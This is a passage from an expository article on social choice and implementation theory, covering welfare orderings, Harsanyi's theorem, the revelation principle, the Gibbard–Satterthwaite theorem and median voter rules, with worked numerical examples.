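for some continuous increasing function g. A g that flattens out as utility rises, such as the square root of positive utilities, gives priority to the worse off. The invariance condition then requires g to be a straight line, which brings back the sum. If continuity goes, the remaining possibilities are leximin, leximax and rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ.

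The second part is less persuasive than the first. An observer who knows the unit of utility but not its zero cannot apply a square root consistently. That limit on the observer's knowledge gives no ethical reason to be indifferent to inequality.

Separability has a stronger defence. Few people would want the choice between the bridge and the library to depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Blackorby and colleagues show that, in a model where people live at different times, full separability follows from Pareto indifference and a requirement to ignore the utilities of people whose lives are over and whose dates and welfare are the same in all the options.

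Rank-weighted rules violate full separability. They multiply each utility by a weight for its rank, with larger weights for lower ranks, and add the results. With weights of 3 for the worse-off person and 1 for the better-off, x scores 3 × 2 + 10 = 16 and y scores 20. These rules need both kinds of comparison. They follow from continuity, strict Pareto, anonymity and a separability condition that applies only when the people involved keep the same ranks. The transfer condition that singled out maximin then ensures that no rank gets a larger weight than a lower rank.

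A third person's welfare can change how these rules rank a reform that affects only two people. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, and a reform raises Ann from 8 to 10 and lowers Ben from 4 to 3. If Cara has 0 throughout, the reform lowers the score from 20 to 19. If she has 20 throughout, it raises the score from 64 to 65. The reform does not affect Cara, but her position changes Ann's and Ben's ranks and therefore their weights. This influence of unaffected people is a drawback, but d'Aspremont and Gevers find the rules attractive because they avoid both the absolute priority of leximin and the sum's indifference to inequality.

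### Ratio scales

When all utilities are positive, an observer may be able to say that x doubles Ann's utility and cuts Ben's by 60% without being able to compare their units. Continuity and strict Pareto then lead to a weighted product:

W(u1, ..., un) = u1^λ1 × ... × un^λn, with every λi positive.

Anonymity makes the exponents equal. The proof in d'Aspremont and Gevers takes logarithms of the utilities. Multiplying Ben's utility by 3 adds ln 3 to its logarithm, so separate changes of unit become separate additions, and the theorem for weighted sums applies to the logarithms. In the example, moving from y to x multiplies Ann's utility by 2 and Ben's by 0.4. The product of these factors is 0.8 whatever units the observer uses, so welfare falls.

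Multiplying people's utilities avoids the need to compare their units, but it requires a meaningful zero for each person. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, published in 1950, uses the outcome without agreement as the zero and multiplies people's gains over it. Someone with a strong fallback position therefore starts with an advantage. This may predict bargains well, but an observer judging social welfare would need a different reason to choose that zero.

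### Choosing the utility functions

These theorems start from utility functions that the observer has already chosen. d'Aspremont and Gevers regard that choice as the most difficult task, since the steps after it are close to mechanical. Arrow suggested imagining oneself in another person's position, with that person's characteristics, and asking which position is better, but two observers who do this carefully can still disagree.

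Combining different people's comparisons of welfare into one raises Arrow's problem again. Roberts (1996) studied ways to do this in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences, any method that meets some mild conditions must adopt one person's comparisons and ignore the rest. With ratio scales, the comparisons can be combined as a weighted product.

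A rule can avoid comparing welfare, as E* does by giving up independence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice does not strictly require comparisons of welfare, but defends the broader claim that it requires comparisons between people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum in 1955 by a different route, without any invariance condition. He had four premises:

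1. The alternatives include lotteries over social states.
2. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, there is a function Ui, known as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, such that the person prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of Ui.
3. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function V.
4. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

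It follows that, apart from an added constant,

V = λ1U1 + ... + λnUn.

If people's preferences are varied enough, strict Pareto makes all the weights positive.

By the fourth premise, V depends only on the vector of expected utilities, so V = W(U1, ..., Un). If a fair coin toss decides between x and y in the example, Ann's expected utility is 7.5 and Ben's is 3.5. By the third premise, W(7.5, 3.5) must be halfway between W(10, 2) and W(5, 5). The product fails this test, since 7.5 × 3.5 is 26.25 and the average of 20 and 25 is 22.5. Only a weighted sum, with or without a constant, passes the test for all pairs of vectors and all probabilities, as W must.

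Harsanyi took this as a justification of utilitarianism. Sen objected in the 1970s that the sum need not be a sum of welfare, and Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Expected utility theory establishes that some function Ui represents a person's choices between lotteries, but not that Ui measures how well off the person is. Suppose Ann's and Ben's welfare equals the number of loaves each has, but both dislike risk, and their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of that number.

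| Loaves for Ann and Ben | Total welfare | Sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 4 | 68 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 36 and 25 | 61 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

Harsanyi's formula sums transformed welfare, with the square root as the transformation g. With equal weights, it selects the second division, and a utilitarian selects the first.

Sen also observed that the weights may change with the profile. If they do, equal weights have no meaning until the observer fixes the utility scales, as with any Bergson–Samuelson W. d'Aspremont and Gevers obtain the unweighted sum by adding anonymity, strict Pareto and the requirement that the same ordering of utility vectors apply to every profile. Even with the unweighted sum, two people with identical preferences can have different influence if the observer scales their utilities differently.

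One reply to the first objection adds a premise that John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is as good for a person as the expected amount of welfare it gives them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then measures welfare, up to the choice of zero and unit. Blackorby and colleagues use this premise in a theorem that covers many profiles, with the same fixed probabilities for everyone, and derive the sum from welfarism, anonymity and weak Pareto. But the premise rules out Ann and Ben's attitude to risk in the table, and caution about one's own welfare is not obviously a mistake.

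Hilary Greaves went further in 2017, arguing that until someone defines a scale, ordinary talk of "welfare" does not determine how large one gain is compared with another. If so, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no independent quantity to misrepresent, and Harsanyi may adopt it as the measure of welfare. The critics then need to explain how they know that Ann's welfare rises in proportion to her loaves. If they can, for instance by pointing to the length and intensity of experiences, their objection stands.

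Peter Diamond disputed the premises themselves in 1967. In a version of his example that d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss, a planner has three ways to distribute a unit of utility, and a coin toss may affect who gets it.

| | Heads: Ann, Ben | Tails: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Plan B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Plan C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The expected total is 1 under every plan, so the unweighted sum ranks all three equally. Many people would rank C first, because Ann and Ben always end up equal, then B, because both have a chance. Ranking B above A conflicts with the third premise: if it makes no difference to society whether Ann or Ben gets the unit, tossing a coin between these outcomes cannot be better than either. Ranking C above B conflicts with the fourth premise, because Ann and Ben each have a one-half chance of the unit under both plans and are indifferent between them.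 In 1992, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal kept expected utility for individuals but dropped it for society, which allows B to rank above A. Ranking C above B requires giving up Pareto indifference for lotteries, which is a much larger concession for a Paretian.

### Goods and self-regarding preferences

The proof of welfarism assigns utilities to states freely, which is impossible with self-regarding preferences because Ann's utility must be higher in a state where she has more of every good. Bordes and colleagues show that the theorem still holds. They connect pairs of allocations through overlapping trios, as in the extension of Arrow's theorem, except that here each trio must allow every combination of utility numbers. Where someone's preference between two allocations is fixed, the proof uses a third allocation that can give everyone the same utilities as one of the two.

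On such domains, independence and Pareto indifference again imply a single ordering of utility vectors for all profiles. The results that use this ordering to derive leximin, sums and rank-weighted rules therefore apply to ordinary economies with several goods. Roberts's version, which does without Pareto indifference, also holds on these domains under somewhat stronger conditions. Its continuity requirement is compatible with every kind of comparison in the table of invariance conditions except ratio scales, which need a further restriction on the domain.

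The method fails when there is a single private good and no public goods, because no triple of alternatives is free. If the good is bread, an observer can rank divisions of it by the smallest number of loaves anyone gets, without making anyone a dictator or comparing people's utilities.

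## From a welfare ordering to a rule that can be implemented

Because a mechanism produces one state rather than a ranking, implementing a welfare ordering means implementing the social choice rule that selects the highest-ranked feasible states at each profile. A profile lists each individual's preference ordering, or their utility function if the welfare ordering requires it, as ranking states by the sum of utilities does.

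### Truthful, weak and full implementation

Theorists use three definitions of implementation. Each depends on a prediction of behaviour, such as dominant strategies or Nash equilibrium.

- Truthful implementation: each person reports their own preferences, and at every profile honest reports are an equilibrium whose outcome is among the states the rule selects.
- Weak implementation: at every profile the mechanism has an equilibrium, and all its equilibrium outcomes are among the states the rule selects.
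- Full implementation: the mechanism implements the rule weakly, and every state the rule selects is also an equilibrium outcome.

A direct mechanism asks people for their preferences. Truthful implementation requires only that honesty be an equilibrium of such a mechanism, so it allows other, bad equilibria. Suppose two neighbours each have a hedge. Each likes the other's hedge short, and either wants their own tall or doesn't care about its height. The planner's rule is to cut a hedge unless its owner wants it tall, so she asks both owners what they want. Honesty is a dominant strategy. But an owner who doesn't care loses nothing by asking for a tall hedge, so this lie is a dominant strategy too. If neither cares about their own hedge's height and both lie, both hedges stay tall, and both neighbours are worse off than if they had been honest.

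The revelation principle explains why direct mechanisms are popular. If a mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy, the planner can instead ask people for their preferences and send the messages they would have sent on their behalf. Reporting honestly is then a dominant strategy. Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, argues that economists misread this result as justifying the study of honest reporting alone, when it shows only that honesty is one of possibly many equilibria. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which the original mechanism has only good equilibria and the direct version adds an inefficient one. They also prove that this problem disappears with dominant strategies if nobody is ever indifferent between two states.

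The problem is worse with Nash equilibrium. In *Interactive Implementation*, Baliga and Sjöström (1999) describe a mechanism for three or more people in which everyone names a state and the planner carries it out if at most one person disagrees. If everyone names the same state, nobody can gain by switching alone, so every state is an equilibrium outcome, not just the one that is best for the planner. A planner who could choose the equilibrium could use this mechanism to implement any rule, which is why theorists usually require every equilibrium to be good.

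Weak and full implementation differ only when a rule selects several states. If the bridge and the library tie for first place, a mechanism that always leads to the bridge is enough for weak implementation. A planner who follows a welfare ordering loses nothing, because she considers the two equally good. The difference matters more for other rules, such as the one that selects all efficient states. If nobody is ever indifferent, letting Ann choose the state weakly implements that rule but ignores everyone else's preferences.

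### Behaviour depends only on preferences

Suppose Ann and Ben each get one more unit of utility from the bridge than from the library, while Cara prefers the library. The table describes two societies that differ only in how much more utility Cara gets from the library than from the bridge.

| | Ann's gain from the bridge | Ben's gain from the bridge | Cara's gain from the library | Higher sum |
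|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Bridge, by 2 to 1.5 |
| Second society | 1 | 1 | 3 | Library, by 3 to 2 |

Whether a message is a dominant strategy, or a best reply to the other messages, depends only on how its sender ranks the outcomes. Each resident ranks the two projects the same way in both societies, so a mechanism that can produce only these projects has the same equilibria in both. For the mechanism to maximize the sum, every equilibrium would have to lead to the bridge in the first society and to the library in the second, which is impossible.

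It would not help if all three residents knew the size of Cara's gain. If the planner asked each of them to report it and believed the majority, honest reports would be a Nash equilibrium, but so would unanimous false ones.

Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, state the general result that only ordinal rules can be implemented, meaning rules whose choice of states depends only on how each person ranks them. This excludes the utilitarian sum, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that it excludes maximin too. The invariance conditions in the theory of welfare comparisons limit what an observer can know, but in implementation a planner can be confident that a unit of utility means the same for everyone and still be unable to use that knowledge. The function E*, which ranks allocations by the lowest fraction of the total stock that anyone finds as good as their own bundle, meets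 the ordinality requirement because it uses only preference orderings.

Payments can help because they add outcomes over which Cara's preferences differ between the two societies. If utility is measured in money, she would pay two units to get the library in the second society but not in the first. Lotteries between the two projects do not help, since in both societies she wants the library to be as likely as possible. With a third project, her choices among lotteries would reveal the relative sizes of her gains, but not how they compare with Ann's. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number can change which state has the highest sum, but never that person's preferences over lotteries.

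### What the choice rule leaves out

A choice rule for a fixed set of feasible states uses only the top of the ordering. If a town can build a bridge, a library or a park, an observer who ranks them in that order chooses the bridge, and so does one who swaps the last two. With ten projects, 362,880 orderings without ties put the bridge first, and a mechanism that implements the choice for one of these orderings implements it for all of them.

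Changing the feasible set would reveal more of the ordering. If the bridge became impossible, the choice between the library and the park would show which ranks higher, and choices from every pair would reveal the whole ordering. Dasgupta and colleagues keep the feasible set fixed, but note that a planner who wants to cover different sets needs a separate mechanism for each.

Arrow's theorem applies if the planner must be able to fully implement the social choice from every pair of states. When only x and y are feasible, people's behaviour can depend only on how they rank x against y. If the planner can fully implement the choice between them, the social ranking of x and y can depend only on those individual rankings, which is Arrow's independence condition. So with at least three states, any ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and can be fully implemented on every pair at every possible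 profile has a dictator. Majority voting avoids a dictator only because its pairwise choices can form a cycle.

E* violates independence because it ranks allocations x and y from the earlier example differently for bread-lovers and wine-lovers, although Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y in both cases. No mechanism limited to x and y can therefore follow E*. If every division of the bread and wine is feasible, bread-lovers and wine-lovers rank some of the other divisions differently, and a mechanism can use those differences to tell the two cases apart.

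### A planner who cannot commit

The lower part of the ordering also matters if the planner can't commit to the mechanism. Many mechanisms discourage false messages by responding to them with outcomes that nobody wants, such as destroying useful goods. These outcomes never occur in equilibrium, so they don't appear in the choice rule. But a planner who received such messages would prefer to do something else, and people who expect this have no reason to fear the threat. The outcome after a deviation therefore depends on the planner's preferences.

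Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, study a planner who hears everyone's messages and then does whatever she thinks best. She doesn't know people's preferences, but they know one another's. With at least three people, there is always an honest equilibrium, in which the planner believes the majority, so no one person can mislead her. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which people send the same messages whatever the truth is. The planner then learns nothing and chooses the best compromise given her initial beliefs. If babbling equilibria count, she can implement her choice rule only if the same state is best at every preference profile.

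Baliga and colleagues therefore exclude equilibria that someone could upset with a credible objection. Roughly, an objection is credible if the person making it would gain from being believed when it is true, but not when it is false.

Suppose Ann may have a job across the river. All the residents know whether she does, but the planner considers both cases equally likely. The planner wants to maximise the sum of utilities. With the job, Ann ranks the bridge first, the park second and the library third. Without it, she ranks the park first, the bridge second and the library third. Ben and Cara always rank the library first, the park second and the bridge third. The table gives the sum of utilities for each project.

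| | Bridge | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has the job | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Ann does not have the job | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7 | 6 |

The planner wants to build the bridge if Ann has the job and the library if she doesn't. If the planner learns nothing, she builds the park. Ann can then object that she has the job and ask for the bridge. The planner can believe her, because without the job Ann would prefer the park to the bridge. The babbling equilibrium therefore fails.

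Now suppose the park is worth five units less to Ann when she has the job, so that its total in the first row is 4. Nobody's ordering changes, and the planner's best project in each case stays the same. But the park's average falls to 4.5, so the best compromise is now the library. Ann prefers the bridge to the library with or without the job, so the planner has no reason to believe her objection. The babbling equilibrium remains, and in it the planner builds the library even when Ann has the job. The choice rule is the same in both versions, but the planner can implement it only in the first, where the park is the best compromise.

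Baliga and colleagues find necessary and sufficient conditions for credible objections to remove every bad equilibrium. Maskin monotonicity, the main condition for Nash implementation by a planner who can commit, is neither necessary nor sufficient. They also construct a rule for an exchange economy that a planner can implement if she can commit but not otherwise, whatever utilities she attaches to the states the rule does not select.

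In *Credible Implementation*, Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie (1993) limit the planner differently. Their planner draws no conclusions from the messages, but may choose only allocations that the rule selects at some profile. In exchange economies, she can implement the rule that selects all efficient allocations except those that give everything to one person. She cannot implement any rule that guarantees efficiency and leaves everyone at least as well off as they started, nor any rule that meets the paper's definition of fairness. They also find that a planner can do worse by knowing more about the economy.

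These results may be too pessimistic for planners with some power to commit. *Time-consistent implementation* (2024) studies governments that incur a loss if they depart from an announced policy. In many macroeconomic games, an arbitrarily small ability to commit is enough for the government to achieve its best time-consistent outcome, though a fully committed government might do better.

In *Mechanism Design without Commitment*, Vartiainen (2014) lets the planner replace the mechanism as often as she likes, but a replacement rules out the original only if she would not replace it in turn. The main application is a sale in which the buyer and the seller each know only their own valuation. The best available mechanism sometimes leaves the good with the seller even though the buyer values it more, which tempts everyone to try again. Vartiainen shows that the planner can still keep this mechanism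 without commitment if it reveals the right amount of information about the two valuations.

### A planner who commits and takes part

Baliga and Sjöström consider a planner who commits to a mechanism but also sends a message in it. The other players are asked to report the true state of affairs, including the size of everyone's utilities, while she reports how she expects them to behave. If they always reverse the truth, she can report this, and the mechanism corrects for it. If they send the same message in two different situations, she can report that and ask for her best compromise. The mechanism then starts a contest in which whoever names the highest number gets their favourite outcome. Anyone can name a higher number, so the contest usually has no equilibrium, and this rules out the bad equilibrium.

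The method works only if the best compromise differs from the best outcome in each situation, since otherwise the planner might have no reason to report the problem. With divisible goods and a smooth welfare function, they differ for almost all initial beliefs, as long as the best allocations give everyone some of every good. The planner can then implement the sum of utilities. Maximin generally fails because it isn't smooth, and its best compromise can be the same as the best allocation for one of the situations.

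The planner's taking part does not help with the bridge and the library, because any compromise is itself one of the two projects. Even with divisible goods, the planner has to predict correctly how people will report, and those people have to know the size of one another's utilities. Maskin and Sjöström explain that the result is consistent with the limit to ordinal rules because, once the planner is a player, her preferences count too, and they change when the size of someone's utility changes.

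### Implementability and the choice of an ordering

The sum of utilities may be the right way to rank states even if no mechanism can follow it, because whether a mechanism exists depends on facts that have little to do with what is good for society. A planner who could observe Cara's gain directly could follow the sum without asking anyone. If she couldn't observe the gain but the residents could make payments, she might still be able to follow the sum. It would be strange if introducing payments made the library better than the bridge.

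Implementability also does not show that an ordering is good. A planner can always implement a rule that builds the bridge at every profile by building it. The rule depends only on which project is ranked first, so she can implement it even if it comes from an observer who ranks the bridge first and every other project in an absurd order. Corchón notes that implementation theory takes the social goal as given, whether it comes from a democratic society, a benevolent planner or a dictator. Serrano likewise separates the normative choice of a goal from the study of the incentives needed to reach it.

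The objection is therefore right about orderings that express a judgement of what is good, as Bergson intended. It has less force if the ordering is meant as a procedure for making decisions, which was Arrow's main interest. A town that chooses projects by the sum of reported utilities will build the wrong one whenever exaggeration changes the result, so the residents have good reason to reject that procedure even if they all accept the sum of utilities as their standard of social welfare.

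## Dominant strategies without payments

The vote between a bridge and a library works well because every resident has a dominant strategy. The planner does not need to know what the residents believe about one another or, as Dasgupta and colleagues put it, anything about their psychology "beyond a basic self-interest". With three or more projects and no payments, a dominant-strategy mechanism can implement very few welfare orderings, for a reason closely tied to Arrow's theorem.

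### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, a planner can replace any mechanism that gives everyone a dominant strategy with a direct one that sends people's messages for them. If g is the original mechanism and si(Ri) is a message that is dominant for person i when their ordering is Ri, the direct mechanism is

h(R1, ..., Rn) = g(s1(R1), ..., sn(Rn)).

Ann cannot gain by reporting a false ordering to h. The planner would only send a message other than sA(RA) for her, and she never prefers the outcome of another message. To find which rules dominant strategies can support, a planner therefore needs to examine only direct mechanisms.

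If nobody is ever indifferent between two states, the dishonest dominant strategies that a direct mechanism can add don't change the outcome. If Ann has two dominant messages, each is at least as good for her as the other, so she is indifferent between their outcomes, which must then be the same state. Changing one person's message at a time shows that every combination of dominant messages leads to that state. Full implementation therefore requires a rule that selects exactly one state at each profile, and a planner whose welfare ordering has ties must decide in advance how to break them. With strict preferences, such a rule is implementable in dominant strategies exactly when it is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

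Dasgupta and colleagues show that relying on people's beliefs about one another does not help a planner who wants honesty to be an equilibrium whatever those beliefs are. Under given beliefs, honesty only has to be each person's best report on average. But Ann might be certain that the others have particular preferences, and those could be any preferences, so honesty must be best for her against each possible profile, which is strategy-proofness.

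### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the main result about strategy-proof rules. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, state it for rules that select one state at each profile. If preferences are unrestricted and the rule selects at least three different states across all profiles, it is implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one person always gets one of their favourite states.

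The requirement of three outcomes matters because a rule that can choose only two outcomes can be strategy-proof without having a dictator. For example, a town that could build a bridge, a library or a park might rule out the park in advance and take a majority vote on the other two. It would then build the bridge or the library even if everyone preferred the park.

Strategy-proofness is a condition on individual reports, while Arrow's conditions are about pairs of states. Dasgupta and colleagues connect them by restating strategy-proofness in terms of pairs. Suppose a change in Ann's report alone moves the outcome from a to b. Her old report must then rank a at least as high as b, and her new report must rank b at least as high as a. Otherwise, someone whose true ordering matched one of the reports would gain by sending the other. Dasgupta and colleagues call this requirement independent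 person-by-person monotonicity.

A stronger version for groups requires, with strict preferences, that if several people change their reports and the outcome moves from a to b, at least one of them has switched from preferring a to preferring b. Under a rule that meets this condition, no group can lie together in a way that benefits all its members.

### Rich domains

The individual and group versions are equivalent if preferences are strict and the domain is rich. Take two admissible orderings, R and R′, and two states, a and b, such that a does not fall relative to b between R and R′. A rich domain always contains a third ordering R″ with two properties:

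- Every state that a matches or beats in R, it also matches or beats in R″.
- Every state that b matches or beats in R′, it also matches or beats in R″.

When all orderings are admissible, R″ can put a and b in the top two places, in the same order as in R′. Single-peaked preferences form a rich domain, and so do the usual preferences over bundles of goods. Laffont and Maskin show that some narrower families are not rich. These include Cobb–Douglas preferences, in which utility is a product such as bread^t × wine^(1−t), and preferences that add a valuation of public projects to an amount of money.

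On a rich domain, a strategy-proof rule also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. Suppose several people change their reports from R to R′ and the outcome moves from a to b, although none of them switched from preferring a to preferring b. Richness guarantees that each of them has a possible report R″ for which a does not fall relative to any alternative when they move from R to R″, and neither does b when they move from R′ to R″. A strategy-proof rule would therefore have to select both a and b when they all report R″, which is impossible.

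### Building an ordering from a choice rule

A choice rule selects only a winner at each profile, but its choices across all profiles contain enough information to compare every pair of states. At a given profile, Dasgupta and colleagues rank a at least as high as b if the rule never selects b at any profile where everyone who prefers a to b at the given profile still does.

Suppose three residents have single-peaked preferences over a small, medium or large park, and the rule selects the middle one of their three favourites. Ann likes the small park best, Ben the medium and Cara the large, and Ben prefers the large park to the small one. At every profile where Ben and Cara both prefer the large park to the small one, neither has the small park as a favourite, so the rule never selects it. The large park therefore ranks at least as high as the small one. It ranks strictly higher because the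 rule can select it even when Ann prefers the small park, if Ben and Cara both like the large park best. The same reasoning for the other pairs shows that the ranking follows majority comparison.

Two theorems describe what this construction achieves when the domain is rich and preferences are strict:

- A rule that selects one state at each profile is implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it maximises some complete comparison of pairs that responds non-negatively to individual rankings. This means that if nobody moves from preferring a to preferring b, then a does not lose ground to b socially.
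- If the rule also satisfies a condition called triple restriction, the comparison can be transitive, which makes it a social ordering rule.

Non-negative response implies Arrow's independence condition because it makes the social ranking of a and b depend only on how people rank those two. If the rule selects each state at some profile, the social ranking can also satisfy weak Pareto.

Any rule that maximises such a comparison is strategy-proof. Suppose Ann reports honestly and the rule chooses a, but she prefers b. The social ranking then places a above b even though her report already supports b. A lie cannot increase her support for b, so it cannot put b above a.

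Conversely, strategy-proofness makes the constructed comparison complete. If neither a nor b ranked at least as high as the other, the rule would select b at some profile where everyone who originally preferred a to b still does, and a at another profile where everyone who originally preferred b to a still does. Nobody switches from preferring a to preferring b between the profile that selects a and the one that selects b, which contradicts the group condition.

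### Why transitivity needs triple restriction

Nothing so far excludes a cycle. Triple restriction requires that, for any profile and any three states, there be a profile with the same individual rankings of those three at which the rule selects one of them. The proof of transitivity then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, but a does not rank at least as high as c.
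2. The rule must then select c at some profile where everyone who originally preferred a to c still does.
3. By triple restriction, there is another profile with the original rankings of a, b and c at which the rule selects one of the three.
4. It cannot select b there, since a ranks at least as high as b. It cannot select c, since b ranks at least as high as c.
5. It must therefore select a. But moving from this profile to the one where it selects c, nobody switches from preferring a to preferring c, so the group condition is violated.

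Without triple restriction, the rule might select a fourth state whenever the three comparisons would otherwise affect the choice. Suppose everyone always ranks a new school first, and people disagree only about how to rank the bridge, the library and the park. The planner always builds the school. Majority comparison fits this rule because the school beats everything else, but it can still rank the other three projects in a cycle. A transitive comparison, such as one that ties those three, also fits, so the planner's choices provide no evidence about how society ranks them.

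### From Arrow to Gibbard and Satterthwaite

Dasgupta and colleagues derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem on an unrestricted domain. They start with a strategy-proof rule that selects each of at least three states at some profile, and they consider only profiles of strict preferences.

1. The rule satisfies the Pareto principle. Suppose it selected b although everyone prefers a. It also selects a at some other profile. Moving from that profile to this one, nobody switches from preferring a to preferring b, so the outcome cannot move from a to b.
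2. The rule satisfies triple restriction. Move any three states to the top of everyone's ranking without changing their order, and the Pareto principle ensures that the rule selects one of them.
3. The rule therefore maximises a social ordering rule that satisfies independence and weak Pareto.
4. By Arrow's theorem, this social ordering rule has a dictator, so the choice rule always selects the dictator's favourite.

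A further argument extends the result to profiles with ties. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) gives a computer-checked derivation of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem and discusses gaps in published proofs.

An observer who uses a Bergson–Samuelson function to judge social welfare can treat independence as a value judgement and reject it, but a planner who relies on dominant strategies cannot where these theorems apply, even if the planner considers only one feasible set. The planner can start from a welfare ordering that violates independence, but if the resulting choices are strategy-proof, some other ordering that satisfies independence leads to the same choices.

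### A parallel proof

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) proves both theorems by the same steps, without deriving one from the other. Serrano gives a version for choice rules, based partly on Reny's proof. With strict preferences, strategy-proofness implies Maskin monotonicity, which means that if rankings change but the selected state does not fall relative to any other state in anyone's ranking, the rule must still select it. If each state is also selected at some profile, the rule must select any state that everyone ranks first.

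1. Start with everyone ranking a first and b last, so the rule selects a. Raise b to the top of one person's ranking after another. At the end everyone ranks b first, so the rule selects b. By monotonicity, the outcome can change only from a to b, and only when b passes a in somebody's ranking. Call the person whose change does this Ann.
2. Move a to the bottom for everyone who changed before Ann, and to just above b at the bottom for everyone after her. With b above a in Ann's ranking, the rule still selects b, because b has not fallen against anything. If Ann puts a back above b, the rule must select a or b. It cannot be b, since monotonicity would then require b at the original profile just before Ann's change.
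3. Now take a third state c. Rearrange the rankings so that a keeps its position relative to every state, Ann ranks a first, c second and b third, and everyone else ranks c above both a and b. The rule still selects a.
4. Swap a and b for the people after Ann, so that everyone except Ann ranks a last. The rule must select a or b. If it selected b, it would still have to do so after everyone moved c to the top, since everyone already prefers c to b. But then everyone would rank c first, so the rule would have to select c.
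5. The rule therefore selects a although everyone except Ann ranks it last. By monotonicity, it selects a whenever Ann ranks it first.

Every state has someone like Ann. This must be the same person for every state, because two such people could rank different states first, and the rule could not select both. Arrow's theorem can be proved the same way by tracking which state is at the top of the social ranking and using independence and weak Pareto in place of monotonicity and unanimity. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, trace the two theorems to a single principle that applies to choice rules and social ordering rules.

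### Which domains escape

Both impossibilities may disappear if the planner can rule out some preferences in advance. Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, assume that preferences are strict and that everyone has the same set of admissible orderings. They show that such a set allows a non-dictatorial social ordering rule with independence and weak Pareto exactly when it allows a non-dictatorial strategy-proof voting procedure.

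A voting procedure here selects a state from every feasible set, respects unanimous preferences, and keeps the same winner if losing options are removed. This consistency condition serves the same purpose as triple restriction does for a single feasible set. The procedure defines a social ranking that places x above y if the procedure selects x when only x and y are feasible. Conversely, any social ranking defines a procedure that selects the highest-ranked feasible state.

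Whether a domain allows a non-dictatorial rule does not depend on the number of people. If such a rule exists for two people, the planner can use it for a thousand by ignoring the other 998. This is a weak way to avoid dictatorship, because most people have no influence. In *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, Blair and Muller characterise the domains that allow rules in which every voter has some power.

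Kalai and Muller also give a test for such domains, based on whether two people can share power without creating a cycle. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, power over one pair can spread to other pairs. If Ann can force x above y, and the orderings x, y, z and y, z, x are both admissible, she can also force x above z. On an unrestricted domain her power spreads to every pair, but single-peaked preferences exclude enough orderings to stop this. Two people can then rank a smaller park above a larger one unless both prefer the larger, which selects the smaller of their two favourite sizes.

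Busetto and Codognato (2009), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions*, found that the voting half of the theorem can fail with infinitely many states. Suppose everyone always wants a larger park, and there is no largest size. Everyone would prefer a larger park than whichever one the procedure selects, so no procedure can respect unanimous preferences. The theorem holds again if the procedure only has to choose from finite sets.

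### The median voter

When an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, choosing the median of their favourite options is strategy-proof and efficient, and it treats everyone alike. If Ann's favourite park size is 2 hectares, Ben's is 5 and Cara's is 9, the median rule selects 5.

| Report | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest: 2, 5, 9 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Ann reports 0 | 5 | 4.67 |
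| Ann reports 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cara reports 12 | 5 | 6.33 |

Ben already gets his favourite size. Ann wants a smaller park, but any report up to 5 leaves the median unchanged, and a higher report can only enlarge the park. Cara, who wants a larger park, likewise can't raise the median by changing her report. If the rule used the average report instead of the median, Ann and Cara would both gain by exaggerating.

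Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how to describe a family of strategy-proof rules with medians. The planner lists the reported favourites together with some fixed numbers and takes the median. For three people, two fixed numbers are enough to produce any efficient rule in the family that treats people alike. If both are 4, the list for Ann, Ben and Cara is 2, 4, 4, 5, 9, and the outcome is 4. The park then differs from 4 hectares only if all three residents want a larger one or all three want a smaller one. If both fixed numbers are 0, the rule selects the smallest favourite. *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences* (2011) proves versions of Moulin's results for preferences over any set of points on a line.

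These rules let the planner choose between welfare orderings, but none of the orderings can take account of strength of preference. If each resident loses one unit of utility for each hectare away from their favourite, the median maximises the sum of utilities, with a total loss of 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. If Cara instead loses three units per hectare, the total loss is 15 at 5 hectares and 11 at 9. The median rule still selects 5 because the favourites are the same.

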